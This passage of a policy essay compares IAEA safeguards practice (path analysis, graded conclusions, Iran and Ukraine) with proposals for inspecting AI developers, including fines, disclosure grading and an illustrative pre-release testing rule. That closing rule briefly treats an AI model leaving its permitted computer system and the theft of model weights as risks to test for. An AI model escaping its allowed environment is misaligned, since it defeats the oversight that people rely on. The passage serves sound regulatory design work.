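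After Iraq, the IAEA began to look at what a state could do with all its facilities together. In 2001 it introduced its first State-level approach, a verification plan for a single state. By the end of 2019 it had written such plans for 132 states, according to *IAEA Safeguards System*, a joint paper by Bytchkov and Cooley, a Russian and an American safeguards expert.

The agency has since revised the method to make the plans more consistent. For each state, a group of IAEA staff now works through five steps:

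1. The group lists the technically plausible paths by which the state could obtain weapons material.
2. It estimates how long each path would take. A path is near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if it takes two to five years, and long term if it takes five years or more.
3. It sets a coverage goal for each path, which is how likely inspectors should be to detect an attempt. Short paths get higher goals, as do those that use sensitive material or processes, such as enrichment.
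4. It gives each step along the path a performance target, so that together the targets meet the coverage goal.
5. It chooses the inspections and other checks that will meet the targets, and decides how often to carry them out and how thorough they should be.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives an example of a path. A state has declared a research reactor and a plant that converts uranium from one chemical form to another. The state could take uranium from the plant, shape it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to make plutonium, and extract the plutonium at a second secret site. Inspectors would try to detect all four steps.

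Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors have a 50 percent chance of noticing the missing uranium, the same chance of noticing the misuse of the reactor, and only a 20 percent chance of finding each of the two secret sites. If the chances are independent, they have an 84 percent chance of detecting at least one step (1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8). If they had no chance of finding the secret sites, the figure would still be 75 percent. Checks at declared facilities can therefore provide much of the chance of detecting a partly secret programme. The state could avoid these checks by also building a secret reactor, but that would take longer and give inspectors another site to find.

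This method can justify very different treatment of two states that signed the same agreement. The state with the conversion plant and the reactor might have a path that takes less than two years. The island with a hospital has no realistic path, so inspectors only need to confirm occasionally that this is still true. If three paths run through the same reactor, one thorough inspection there can cover all of them and may be worth more than three visits elsewhere.

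#### Where judgement enters

The time estimates matter because a path counts as near term at 23 months but not at 25. To make the estimates comparable, experts from member states helped the IAEA define a model secret facility. The model has standard times for processing one significant quantity and comes with a list of the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build such a plant. Thirteen countries, including Russia and the United States, supported this work.

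The IAEA also takes account of six "State-specific factors":

- the state's safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about it
- its nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the abilities of its nuclear accounting authority
- whether inspectors can use methods such as remote cameras and unannounced visits
- how well the state cooperates
- the IAEA's past experience there

A state's technical abilities are mostly a matter of engineering, but its cooperation is harder to assess objectively. Cooley and Moran's *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* concludes that state-specific factors as a whole cannot be meaningfully quantified, though indicators could work for some parts. It also argues that poor cooperation should not alter the IAEA's objectives or their priority, because it does not create a new path to a bomb, but that inspectors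 may need more visits to meet them.

Even if a national authority carries out its own inspections and keeps good records, the IAEA cannot easily use them to reduce its own work, because the authority is usually part of the government. If the government diverted material, the IAEA would have to assume that the authority was helping. Cooley and Moran report that the agency had not found a way to rely on such records without losing effectiveness. It has been able to save effort through joint inspections and shared equipment with Euratom, because its inspectors still reach their own findings.

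#### Results for 45 states

By June 2025 the IAEA had applied the revised method to 45 states. In almost all of them, the expected number of field visits per year stayed the same or fell, and in a few it rose slightly. The focus of the visits sometimes shifted within a state. The IAEA says the new procedure has produced "consistent, well documented, and reproducible results".

These 45 states were the easier cases because all of them had an Additional Protocol and the IAEA had already concluded that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The agency was still adapting the method for states without that conclusion, which include Iran and Syria, and had not yet considered how it might work for the five recognised nuclear powers. Accusations of bias are most likely over states that the IAEA does not yet fully trust, and the 45 results provide little evidence about those states.

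The agency also needed the new plans to fit its existing resources, which is reasonable but makes the small change in the number of visits less informative. The old number may have been about right, or the IAEA may have chosen targets it could meet with the resources it had. Publishing the coverage goals and how often inspectors met them would help to tell these explanations apart.

### The dispute over political judgement

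An open dispute over the State-level approach began in 2012. Mayhew explains in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* that some member states objected to the idea and to how the IAEA had communicated it. The agency responded with two long reports and a series of meetings, but the argument continued.

The IAEA argues that it can treat states differently and still be fair if it applies the same method to all of them. It says that basing goals on a state's technical capabilities, safeguards agreement and safeguards conclusion lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". Path analysis assesses what a state could do, without judging its intentions. Staff may consider only the six listed factors, so they cannot add another, such as hostility to the United States. The approach gives inspectors no new legal powers. Under the standard safeguards agreement,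 the IAEA must also concentrate on material that could readily become a weapon and do as little as possible elsewhere, which it cannot do if it treats every state alike.

Russia restated its opposition at the 2026 NPT review conference. In *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, its delegate said that the approach remained "merely an experiment" until the IAEA's leadership gave the Board of Governors a comprehensive report to consider and decide on. He added that the agency should draw conclusions only from information whose credibility it was prepared to defend in open debate.

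The complaint about information is more serious, and people who know the IAEA well share it. *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, who used to head the agency's office for verification and security policy, as saying that the approach "gradually became politicized" as the IAEA came to rely, to some extent, on intelligence from certain states. Such a state may report that another country is buying equipment on the black market, but forbid the IAEA to show that country the evidence. The agency cannot independently verify the intelligence, and the accused country cannot see the evidence in order to rebut it. Rauf added that much of the early support for the approach came from the United States, including its nuclear weapons laboratories, and that this drew the approach into the US rivalry with Russia.

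Rauf gave the interview to the PIR Center, a Russian think tank he advises, but he did not simply take Russia's side. He said that intelligence could justify the IAEA asking a question, but that the agency needed further evidence before going beyond that. He added that the agency consults member states about its methods and that observers again regard it as technically independent under its current head, Rafael Grossi.

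Bytchkov and Cooley raised more practical objections, using figures up to 2019. The results depended on each group's judgement of how quickly a state could acquire a missing technology. The plans were internal documents that even the state concerned could not read, and nobody outside the agency had assessed them. The revised method answers part of this criticism by standardising the time estimates and adding the performance targets that Bytchkov and Cooley had asked for, but it doesn't provide an outside assessment.

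Secrecy serves a purpose, since a government that could read its own plan would learn which path inspectors watched least. But it also prevents critics from proving bias and the IAEA from disproving it. Judging by what is public, the agency has a good case that its method is technical, but a weaker case that the information it uses is free of politics. The approach seems too widely used to be called an experiment, since the IAEA had written plans for 132 states, but Russia is right that a fuller report would be useful. The European Union, which supports the approach, also asked for more information about it in June 2026.

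#### Evidence that could settle it

Some of the disagreement is about law and who should control the IAEA, and data will not resolve that. But a small panel could test the predictions that follow from the charge of political judgement. Russia and the United States could each nominate members, who would read the plans in Vienna under the agency's confidentiality rules and publish only totals.

The panel could give two groups of IAEA staff the same file with the state's name removed, and ask each to estimate the paths and set the targets. If the groups usually agreed, there would be little room for political preference. If one group found a path of 18 months and the other found one of four years, the standard times would not be making the estimates consistent. Staff could recognise some real states from their reactors, so the panel should also include files for invented states.

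The panel could also compare states that have similar nuclear industries and the same kind of agreement. If those allied with the United States received 30 percent fewer inspection days than the rest, that would support Russia's suspicion but not prove it, because the allies might have accepted more remote cameras, which reduce the need for visits. The panel would have to compare only states that also have similar monitoring equipment, and there may be too few of them for a firm answer.

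The most useful test would be for the staff to draw up the plan for each state twice, once with intelligence from other governments and once without it. If the two versions were nearly the same, Rauf's concern would matter little for the division of inspections, although it might still matter for accusations against particular states. If the intelligence changed a plan substantially, the panel could check whether the IAEA had found independent support for that intelligence. A record of how many tips from each government later proved correct would also help.

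Results like these would sway a fair-minded observer, whichever way they came out. The closest evidence available now is the IAEA's statement that its results are reproducible, but the IAEA is the organisation whose impartiality is in question.

### Dividing inspections among AI developers

A regulator of AI companies will face the same choices with fewer parties and less experience. It should focus its effort where a violation could do the most harm and where it knows least about whether one has occurred. The amount a company publishes is a poor guide to both the possible harm and the regulator's uncertainty.

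A company that publishes a great deal gives outsiders more to criticise, so a regulator that follows complaints will keep inspecting the company it already knows best. Other companies will notice and publish less. But a regulator that rewards long reports with fewer inspections lets companies substitute paperwork for compliance. The regulator should reduce inspections in return for a report only to the extent that somebody has checked it.

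Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models. The first publishes 400 pages of test results, and independent testers have confirmed the main ones. The second publishes ten pages but has shown the regulator everything, and the same testers have confirmed its results. The regulator puts the chance of an undiscovered serious violation at 2 percent for both. The third publishes 400 pages that nobody has checked, and the regulator puts the chance at 10 percent. If inspections detect violations equally well at all three companies, inspecting the third is worth five times as much as inspecting either of the others.

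The 2 and 10 percent figures are judgements, and companies will dispute them, just as states dispute the IAEA's. Path analysis can make such judgements easier to examine. To steal a model, an attacker has to get into the developer's network, reach the weights, copy them out unnoticed and find enough chips to run them. The regulator can estimate how hard each step would be at each company, using the same definitions for all. If a company publishes its weights, no one needs to steal them, but the path to misuse is the shortest, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove its safeguards. Inspectors should therefore skip the staged break-ins at such a company and spend the time testing the model before its release.

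Standard times would need revising much more often for AI than for nuclear safeguards. The chemistry of extracting plutonium changes slowly, so an estimate may stay accurate for years. Between two AI inspections, a new model or a cheaper training method could shorten a path from a year to a month.

The sampling formula also suggests which AI items to sample. A developer may have only two or three models that could cause a catastrophe. If inspectors chose one of three at random, they would miss a single violation two times out of three, so they should test all of them. Sampling makes more sense for items that a company has by the thousand, such as training logs or employee accounts with access to the weights. A ceiling based on the number of sites, like the OPCW's, would work badly, because a company with one data centre could hold the most dangerous model. A limit on the days that inspectors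 may spend on each model would protect companies from harassment without exempting the most dangerous models from inspection.

Any ranking of companies by risk will contain mistakes, so the regulator should choose some inspections at random. With 40 developers and 10 inspections a year, it could inspect the eight companies with the highest priority and draw the other two by lot from the remaining 32. Each of those 32 would have about a 6 percent chance of being inspected, so none could be sure of avoiding it.

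The visits drawn by lot would also test the ranking. If inspectors found serious problems on them as often as on the targeted visits, the ranking would not be helping the regulator choose where to inspect. At two visits a year, this would take a long time to establish, perhaps a decade if serious problems are rare. The regulator should therefore record before every visit how likely it thinks a violation is, and let an outside panel compare those estimates with what inspectors found.

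## Reporting results and responding to missing evidence

After the inspections, the verifier has to tell the other parties what it found and how much it was able to check. "No violation found" is not enough on its own, because inspectors could write it whether they had searched a whole country or seen none of the sites.

### The IAEA's graded conclusions

The IAEA's yearly conclusion for a state may cover all nuclear material, which is called the broader conclusion, or only declared material. For some states, the agency draws no conclusion. A state needs an Additional Protocol to receive the broader conclusion. Shimizu, speaking for Japan, pointed out that without one the agency cannot credibly assure others that a state has no undeclared material (*Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, 2026).

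| Conclusion for 2025 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities, and the evaluation of possible undeclared material continues | 63 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities, but the state has no Additional Protocol in force | about 33 |
| No conclusion for part of the declared material | 1 (Iran) |
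| No conclusion, because the state still has the 1974 small quantities protocol | about 11 |

The European Union gave the figures of 75 and 63 to the IAEA's Board in June 2026. The figure of 33 is an estimate by subtraction. Xinhua reported that the IAEA worked in 191 states in 2025. Subtracting the five recognised nuclear powers and the three states outside the NPT leaves 183. The counts leave out North Korea, which expelled the inspectors in 2009.

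This wording took years to develop. Before 1991, the IAEA's yearly statement generally reported that all the material under safeguards was accounted for, but this did not cover material that a state had hidden. In its statement for 1991, after the discoveries in Iraq, the agency admitted that violations "could occur without detection". It first used the phrase "broader conclusion" in its report for 1999, to describe the results for two states. Since the report for 2003, it has grouped its conclusions by type of agreement, so readers can see where its inspectors had the most access.

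The top grade also lets the IAEA streamline its checks in the United Arab Emirates, according to *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026). Low-enriched uranium cannot be used in a bomb unless someone enriches it further, so once the IAEA is satisfied that a state has no hidden enrichment plant, it can monitor the declared uranium less closely. A state that loses the grade can expect more inspections.

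### Iran and Ukraine

Ukraine and Iran both had declared material that inspectors could not verify in 2025, and the IAEA reported on them differently.

The agency again withheld the broader conclusion from Ukraine because of conditions outside the country's control, but it still drew the conclusion about declared material. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna credited that conclusion to the agency's work in the field. Ukraine therefore belongs with the 63 states in the second row of the table, most of which have no war on their territory. The grade alone doesn't distinguish an unfinished evaluation from a blocked one. The verifier could fix this by stating next to each grade how much material it could not check and why.

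Iran's gap is larger, and the reasons for it are in dispute. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing, since 2019, to cooperate fully over undeclared material. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined later. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the bombing started. That is up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about this material or the rest of the material Iran had declared at several facilities.

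Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, says in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect and blames the victim. France, Germany, Britain and the United States responded to such arguments in a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections, but said Iran could host inspectors when it saw an advantage.

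A verifier can test an explanation like Iran's by looking at places where it does not apply. Of Iran's 22 declared facilities, 13 were not bombed in June 2025. Three of these are at the Bushehr power plant, the only site that inspectors reached in the spring of 2026. Bomb damage from 2025 cannot explain the lack of access to the other ten. But the agency had stopped its inspections because of a new war that began in February 2026. By November, the war was a weaker explanation too. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had again visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The four governments cited the agency's head as saying that no technical reason prevented access to the bombed sites.

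Iran could also have sent documents without letting inspectors in. The IAEA offered to review the design of the Isfahan plant in Tehran instead of at the site, and had said in an earlier report that it was ready to take Iran's security concerns into account (IAEA, 2026). Yet in mid-November the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

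Iran has a serious reason for caution. A document giving the location of 440 kg of highly enriched uranium would be very useful to an air force planning another attack, and the IAEA cannot guarantee that nobody would leak it. The attacks explain the missing evidence well for the summer of 2025 but less well for the autumn of 2026, when the agency was asking only for "incremental steps", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Whatever Iran's motive, by November inspectors had not seen this uranium for 17 months, against the one-month target in the IAEA's older criteria.

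### One grade for each AI company

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index. The summer 2026 edition gives each of nine companies a single overall grade. The Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged the results. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

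The evidence came from material published by 3 June 2026 and from a questionnaire about subjects that companies seldom discuss in public, such as whistleblowing and the internal use of new models. Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire.

| Company | Score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ | Yes |
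| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) | 0.88 | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

The five companies that answered took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have earned marks for practices that the companies that didn't answer also follow. Answering also counts directly, as one of the 37 indicators. That indicator can't be worth very much, because Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

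The Institute notes that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, and that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. In its summer 2025 edition, it explained that publishing information and self-regulation are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies have less need to regulate themselves because the state already does so. This context is fair, but it probably wouldn't justify raising an F for risk assessment, since the tests filed with the Chinese regulator have no pass mark for help with biological weapons.

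The questionnaire's stated purpose is to fill gaps in what companies disclose, which is in effect an admission that poor disclosure is hard to tell from poor practice. An F for risk assessment could mean that a company ran no tests for dangerous abilities, or that it ran them and told nobody outside. Mistral, for example, has signed the EU's code of practice, so the AI Office may hold a confidential report that the Institute's experts would never see.

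### Separate marks for evidence and conduct

A verifier can avoid this confusion by giving two marks. The evidence mark tells readers how much the verifier could check:

| Evidence mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | The verifier confirmed the declaration and also searched for anything missing from it |
| 2 | The verifier confirmed what the party declared |
| 1 | The verifier has only the party's own account |
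| 0 | The verifier has no usable account |

The verifier gives each duty a conduct mark of "met", "breached" or "cannot tell". To write "met", the verifier needs an evidence mark of 2 for a duty that covers only declared items and 3 for a duty that covers undeclared items. The verifier can write "breached" at any evidence level, because a single well-documented violation proves a breach.

The verifier also records the reason for any gap in the evidence, such as a protected secret, a lack of staff, events outside the party's control or a refusal. If it doesn't know the reason, it should say so. For the island with one hospital, the record might read "evidence 1, cannot tell, short of staff". The evidence mark would rise to 2 after an inspector had weighed the shielding.

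For Iran's highly enriched uranium, the evidence mark would be 1 and the conduct mark for keeping it out of weapons would be "cannot tell". The conduct mark for cooperating with inspectors would be "breached", as the Board found in June 2025. If a single grade combined these two conduct marks, some readers might take the proven failure to cooperate as proof of a bomb programme. Others might treat the uncertainty about a bomb as an excuse for that failure.

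In the AI Safety Index, an F for risk assessment could become "evidence 0, cannot tell" for one company and "evidence 2, breached" for another. The objection is that "cannot tell" looks much better than F, so a careless company would prefer to stay silent. Paul Milgrom examined a similar situation in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). If buyers assume the worst about a silent seller, every seller whose product is better than the worst has a reason to disclose its quality, and only the worst stay silent. A low grade for silence gives companies the same reason to disclose.

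But the result depends on the seller having the information and being able to reveal it without expense or harm, and on buyers knowing this. These conditions roughly hold for a large AI company asked for the date of its last safety test, but not for a ministry with no records or a laboratory whose test questions would help someone make a pathogen. The verifier can keep most of the pressure to disclose by never giving a party rated "cannot tell" a benefit reserved for "met". For instance, a developer that needs a "met" to qualify for lighter inspection would gain nothing by hiding its results.

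### How much silence should count

Suppose 1,000 parties owe a report and 100 of them are violating the standard. The table compares a system in which almost all compliant parties report with one in which many cannot.

| | Compliant parties usually report | Compliant parties often cannot report |
|---|---|---|
| Violators who stay silent | 50 of 100 (50 percent) | 60 of 100 (60 percent) |
| Compliant parties who stay silent | 45 of 900 (5 percent) | 450 of 900 (50 percent) |
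| Chance that a silent party is a violator | 50 / 95, or about 53 percent | 60 / 510, or about 12 percent |

In the first system, a silent party has about a 53 percent chance of being in violation, up from 10 percent before its silence is considered, which clearly justifies an investigation. In the second, the chance rises only to about 12 percent, and a verifier that punished every silent party would punish 450 compliant parties along with 60 violators.

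In the second system, offering help makes continued silence much stronger evidence of a violation. Suppose the verifier offers staff and simpler forms to all 510 silent parties. If 90 percent of the compliant ones then report but only 10 percent of the violators do, 45 compliant parties and 54 violators remain silent, so a party that is still silent has about a 55 percent chance of being a violator. The verifier should therefore make the offer before imposing any penalty.

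These results depend on how common violations are. If only 10 of the 1,000 parties were violators, silence in the first system would raise the chance of a violation from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Nobody knows the true rates at the start, but the verifier can estimate them by visiting a random sample of silent parties and recording what it finds. The rates also have to fit the circumstances. For Iran, the verifier would need the rates at which honest and dishonest states stay silent after being bombed, and there are far too few cases to estimate those.

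The verifier can also learn from which questions a company leaves unanswered. A company that answers none of 20 questions may have nobody to answer them, but one that answers 19 in detail and skips the one about its internal models clearly has the staff, so the verifier should ask about the skipped question first.

### Inability or unwillingness?

Political scientists and lawyers have argued since the 1990s about why states break agreements. *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that governments put a great deal of effort into negotiating treaties and usually intend to keep them. It attributes failures to comply more often to unclear wording, a lack of capacity or slow social and economic change than to a decision to cheat. Because sanctions are expensive and governments seldom sustain them for long, the paper instead recommends collecting information,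 asking for explanations, settling what the rule means and helping the state follow it.

The record on chemical weapons laws fits this account well. Nearly all the states without such laws have at least drafted them, and hardly any have an obvious motive to avoid passing them.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They did not dispute that most states keep most agreements, but argued that states tend to sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance with these shallow agreements doesn't show that enforcement is unnecessary, because states have little reason to cheat on them. A deep agreement gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

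Suppose a yearly report costs a developer $100,000, delaying its best model by six months would cost $1 billion, and a reputation for breaking promises would cost $5 million in lost business. Protecting its reputation is reason enough for the developer to file the report, but not to accept the delay.

A high compliance rate alone cannot settle the argument, since both sides predict it. Cases where a rule was expensive to follow are more useful, and Ronald Mitchell studied one in *Regime Design Matters* (1994). Treaties had long limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but crews often ignored the limits because hardly anyone could catch them. Later rules required tankers to carry expensive equipment that reduced the need to discharge oil, and almost all owners installed it. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the equipment, and a ship without it could not get the required certificates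 and risked detention in port.

This supports Downs and his colleagues on the need for enforcement, but the enforcement that worked was the almost automatic loss of something the owner needed in order to trade. The case also supports part of the Chayeses' argument, because a clear rule that inspectors could easily check accounted for much of the compliance.

For AI, management should be enough to handle most failures to file a report, while enforcement matters more for promises to pause or to delay a release. But a company that breaks one of those promises may hide it by not filing a report, so continued failure to report must eventually lead to a consequence the company would rather avoid.

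### A sequence of responses

The following sequence starts with management and ends with enforcement. The numbers are illustrative.

| Step | When it begins | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Question | As soon as evidence is missing | Sends a numbered, dated question, which the party has 30 days to answer or to say why it can't |
| Help | Within 60 days of being told that the party cannot answer | Sends staff, training or a simpler form, or agrees on another way to protect a secret |
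| Deadline | When help has begun or the party has declined it | Fixes a date that depends on how soon the missing item could cause harm |
| Outside check | When the deadline passes | Sends inspectors or an independent evaluator to obtain the evidence directly |
| Loss of privileges | 30 days after the party refuses the check | Withdraws benefits such as lighter inspection or a vote |
| Penalty | After an independent body finds the party at fault | Asks a court, regulator or council for a fine, a trade restriction or an order to stop |

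The deadline should vary most. The island could have two years, because 50 kg of depleted uranium is not going to become a weapon. A developer that cannot account for a copy of its most dangerous model might get two days. The verifier should also be able to skip steps in an emergency, provided it records its reasons and a separate body reviews them within, say, a week.

Protective measures should not wait for the later steps. If nobody knows whether a model is safe, the developer should hold back its release while the question is open, even if an earthquake destroyed the test records. Unlike a fine, which is a punishment, this precaution requires no finding of fault. The IAEA made a similar distinction when it withheld the broader conclusion for Ukraine without accusing the country of anything.

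In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a similar order for regulators of business, drawn as a pyramid with persuasion at the base and the loss of a licence at the tip. They argued that persuasion works better when a company knows that the regulator can and will go further. The regulator must also be willing to return to milder measures, so a party that supplies the evidence should regain its privileges on a known date.

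### How the treaty record compares

Under CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, members that don't report can lose a privilege. Each member must report its wildlife trade every year. If a member sends no report for three years in a row without an adequate reason, the convention's Standing Committee can recommend that the others stop trading listed species with it. Several countries have sent their overdue reports and recovered their trade. This works because the reports take fairly little effort to produce, and the trade is worth more than that effort.

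When Russia announced in 1995 that it could not stop making chlorofluorocarbons on time, the other parties to the Montreal Protocol combined help with pressure. They asked for data and a plan, restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, and tied international funding to its progress. Russia ended production in 2000, nearly five years late. A fine would probably have achieved little because Russia's economy had collapsed, and money without conditions might have kept the old factories running.

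The later steps have worked less well against governments determined to hide a weapons programme. Suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021 had no visible effect on its declaration while Assad remained in power.

In Iran's case, the IAEA asked questions for years before the Board's finding in June 2025. Israel attacked the next day. It had prepared the attack long before, so the finding probably did not cause it, but other governments may still conclude that an adverse finding can be followed by an attack. On 9 September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a procedure for restarting inspections. Later that month the UN's earlier sanctions resolutions on Iran returned, though Iran, Russia and China dispute the legality of this. The *U.S. Statement* (2025), delivered on 20 November, used their return to argue for a new Board resolution. The Board adopted one, and the same day Iran declared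 the Cairo agreement over.

The penalties coincided with less access, but sanctions alone are hard to blame, since bombing had already changed what Iran stood to lose by talking to inspectors. The case does show a weakness in any such sequence, because a party that has already suffered the worst step has little left to fear. An offer to lift particular sanctions once inspectors had seen and measured the uranium might give Iran a better reason to cooperate, because the reward would depend on providing the missing evidence. Iran would still fear another attack, and the IAEA has no power to remove that fear.

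### Fines in AI law

Under AI laws, by contrast, courts can easily make a company pay, but some of the fines are too small to matter. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow the company's own framework. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

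For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million in Europe and $1 million in California, or about 53 minutes of revenue. If the company expected a 50 percent chance of being caught and fined, the expected cost of a violation in California would be $500,000, far less than the value of releasing a major model a week earlier. Publicity, lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost, and the state could count several violations, so the law could still deter violations. But a flat maximum is a much smaller threat to the largest developers than to a company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold.

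The EU also comes closest to the full sequence. Its AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue and then demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine one that withholds documents, supplies misleading information or refuses access. These enforcement powers have applied only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how they work. Under California's law, enforcement goes more directly to court, which is appropriate when a company ignores a clear duty but clumsy when a report is merely incomplete.

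A daily penalty that stops when the evidence arrives suits missing evidence better than a single fine, because the party can limit what it pays by answering. The European Commission used one against Microsoft, which it had ordered in 2004 to give competitors complete technical documents for connecting their software to Windows. In July 2006 it charged the company €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days, and threatened to double the daily rate. Microsoft blamed unclear instructions, much as the Chayeses would have predicted, but delivered revised documents that November. The daily charge was less than 2 percent of Microsoft's daily revenue, which may be why the company took so long. A regulator that needs an answer about a dangerous model within days would have to set a much higher starting penalty, or keep the model off the market until the answer arrives.

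## A worked example: one rule for four AI developers

By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development if their rivals did the same, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But they would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on "identical and verifiable terms". The proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

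This example uses an invented rule to show how developers that cannot disclose equally can all follow the same rule, even though they cannot all provide the same evidence.

### What the companies and governments have said

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies keep training models rather than pause, but take enough time to make them safe. Outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

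In Amodei's three-step plan, each company gives a team of evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies agree on common standards, and governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

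Amodei also said that democracies should not slow down by more than their companies' lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China. If that lead were six months, a seven-month delay would be too long. But there is no agreed way to measure the lead, and estimating it requires information about unreleased Chinese models, which is the kind of information the parties find hardest to disclose.

Anthropic's offer has also shifted. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation instead. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he wants a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that Amodei would support a general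 pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. These positions are compatible if he thinks such a freeze is unachievable, but a rival could reasonably wonder which offer Anthropic would accept.

The governments have agreed on less. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China decided to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matches the American one on both points. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side has made clear which incidents would qualify or what it would tell the other.

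US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November, however, Donald Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. None of this provides for a common test or an inspector.

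At home, the White House has relied on voluntary promises. In September, six American companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the terms amounted to "police yourselves".

### The rule

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's view of what governments could agree on. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. A duty to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The example uses the testing duty and extends it to models that a developer uses only internally. It assumes that both governments accept a small international verifier,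 and all its numbers are illustrative.

> A developer notifies the verifier before any training run of more than 10^24 operations, even if the run starts from someone else's model. The developer then gives the finished model a screening test of 100 secret tasks in biology, hacking and AI research. A model that completes 50 or more is a covered model. Nobody may use a covered model, even inside the developer's organisation, until it has passed the safety tests and ten staged attempts to steal its weights have failed. A model fails the safety tests if it gives dangerous help, or leaves its permitted computer system, in more than 2 of 200 trials. Before the developer publishes the weights, the model must pass the same tests again after testers have spent two weeks trying to remove its safeguards. The developer reports every serious incident within 15 days of discovering it.

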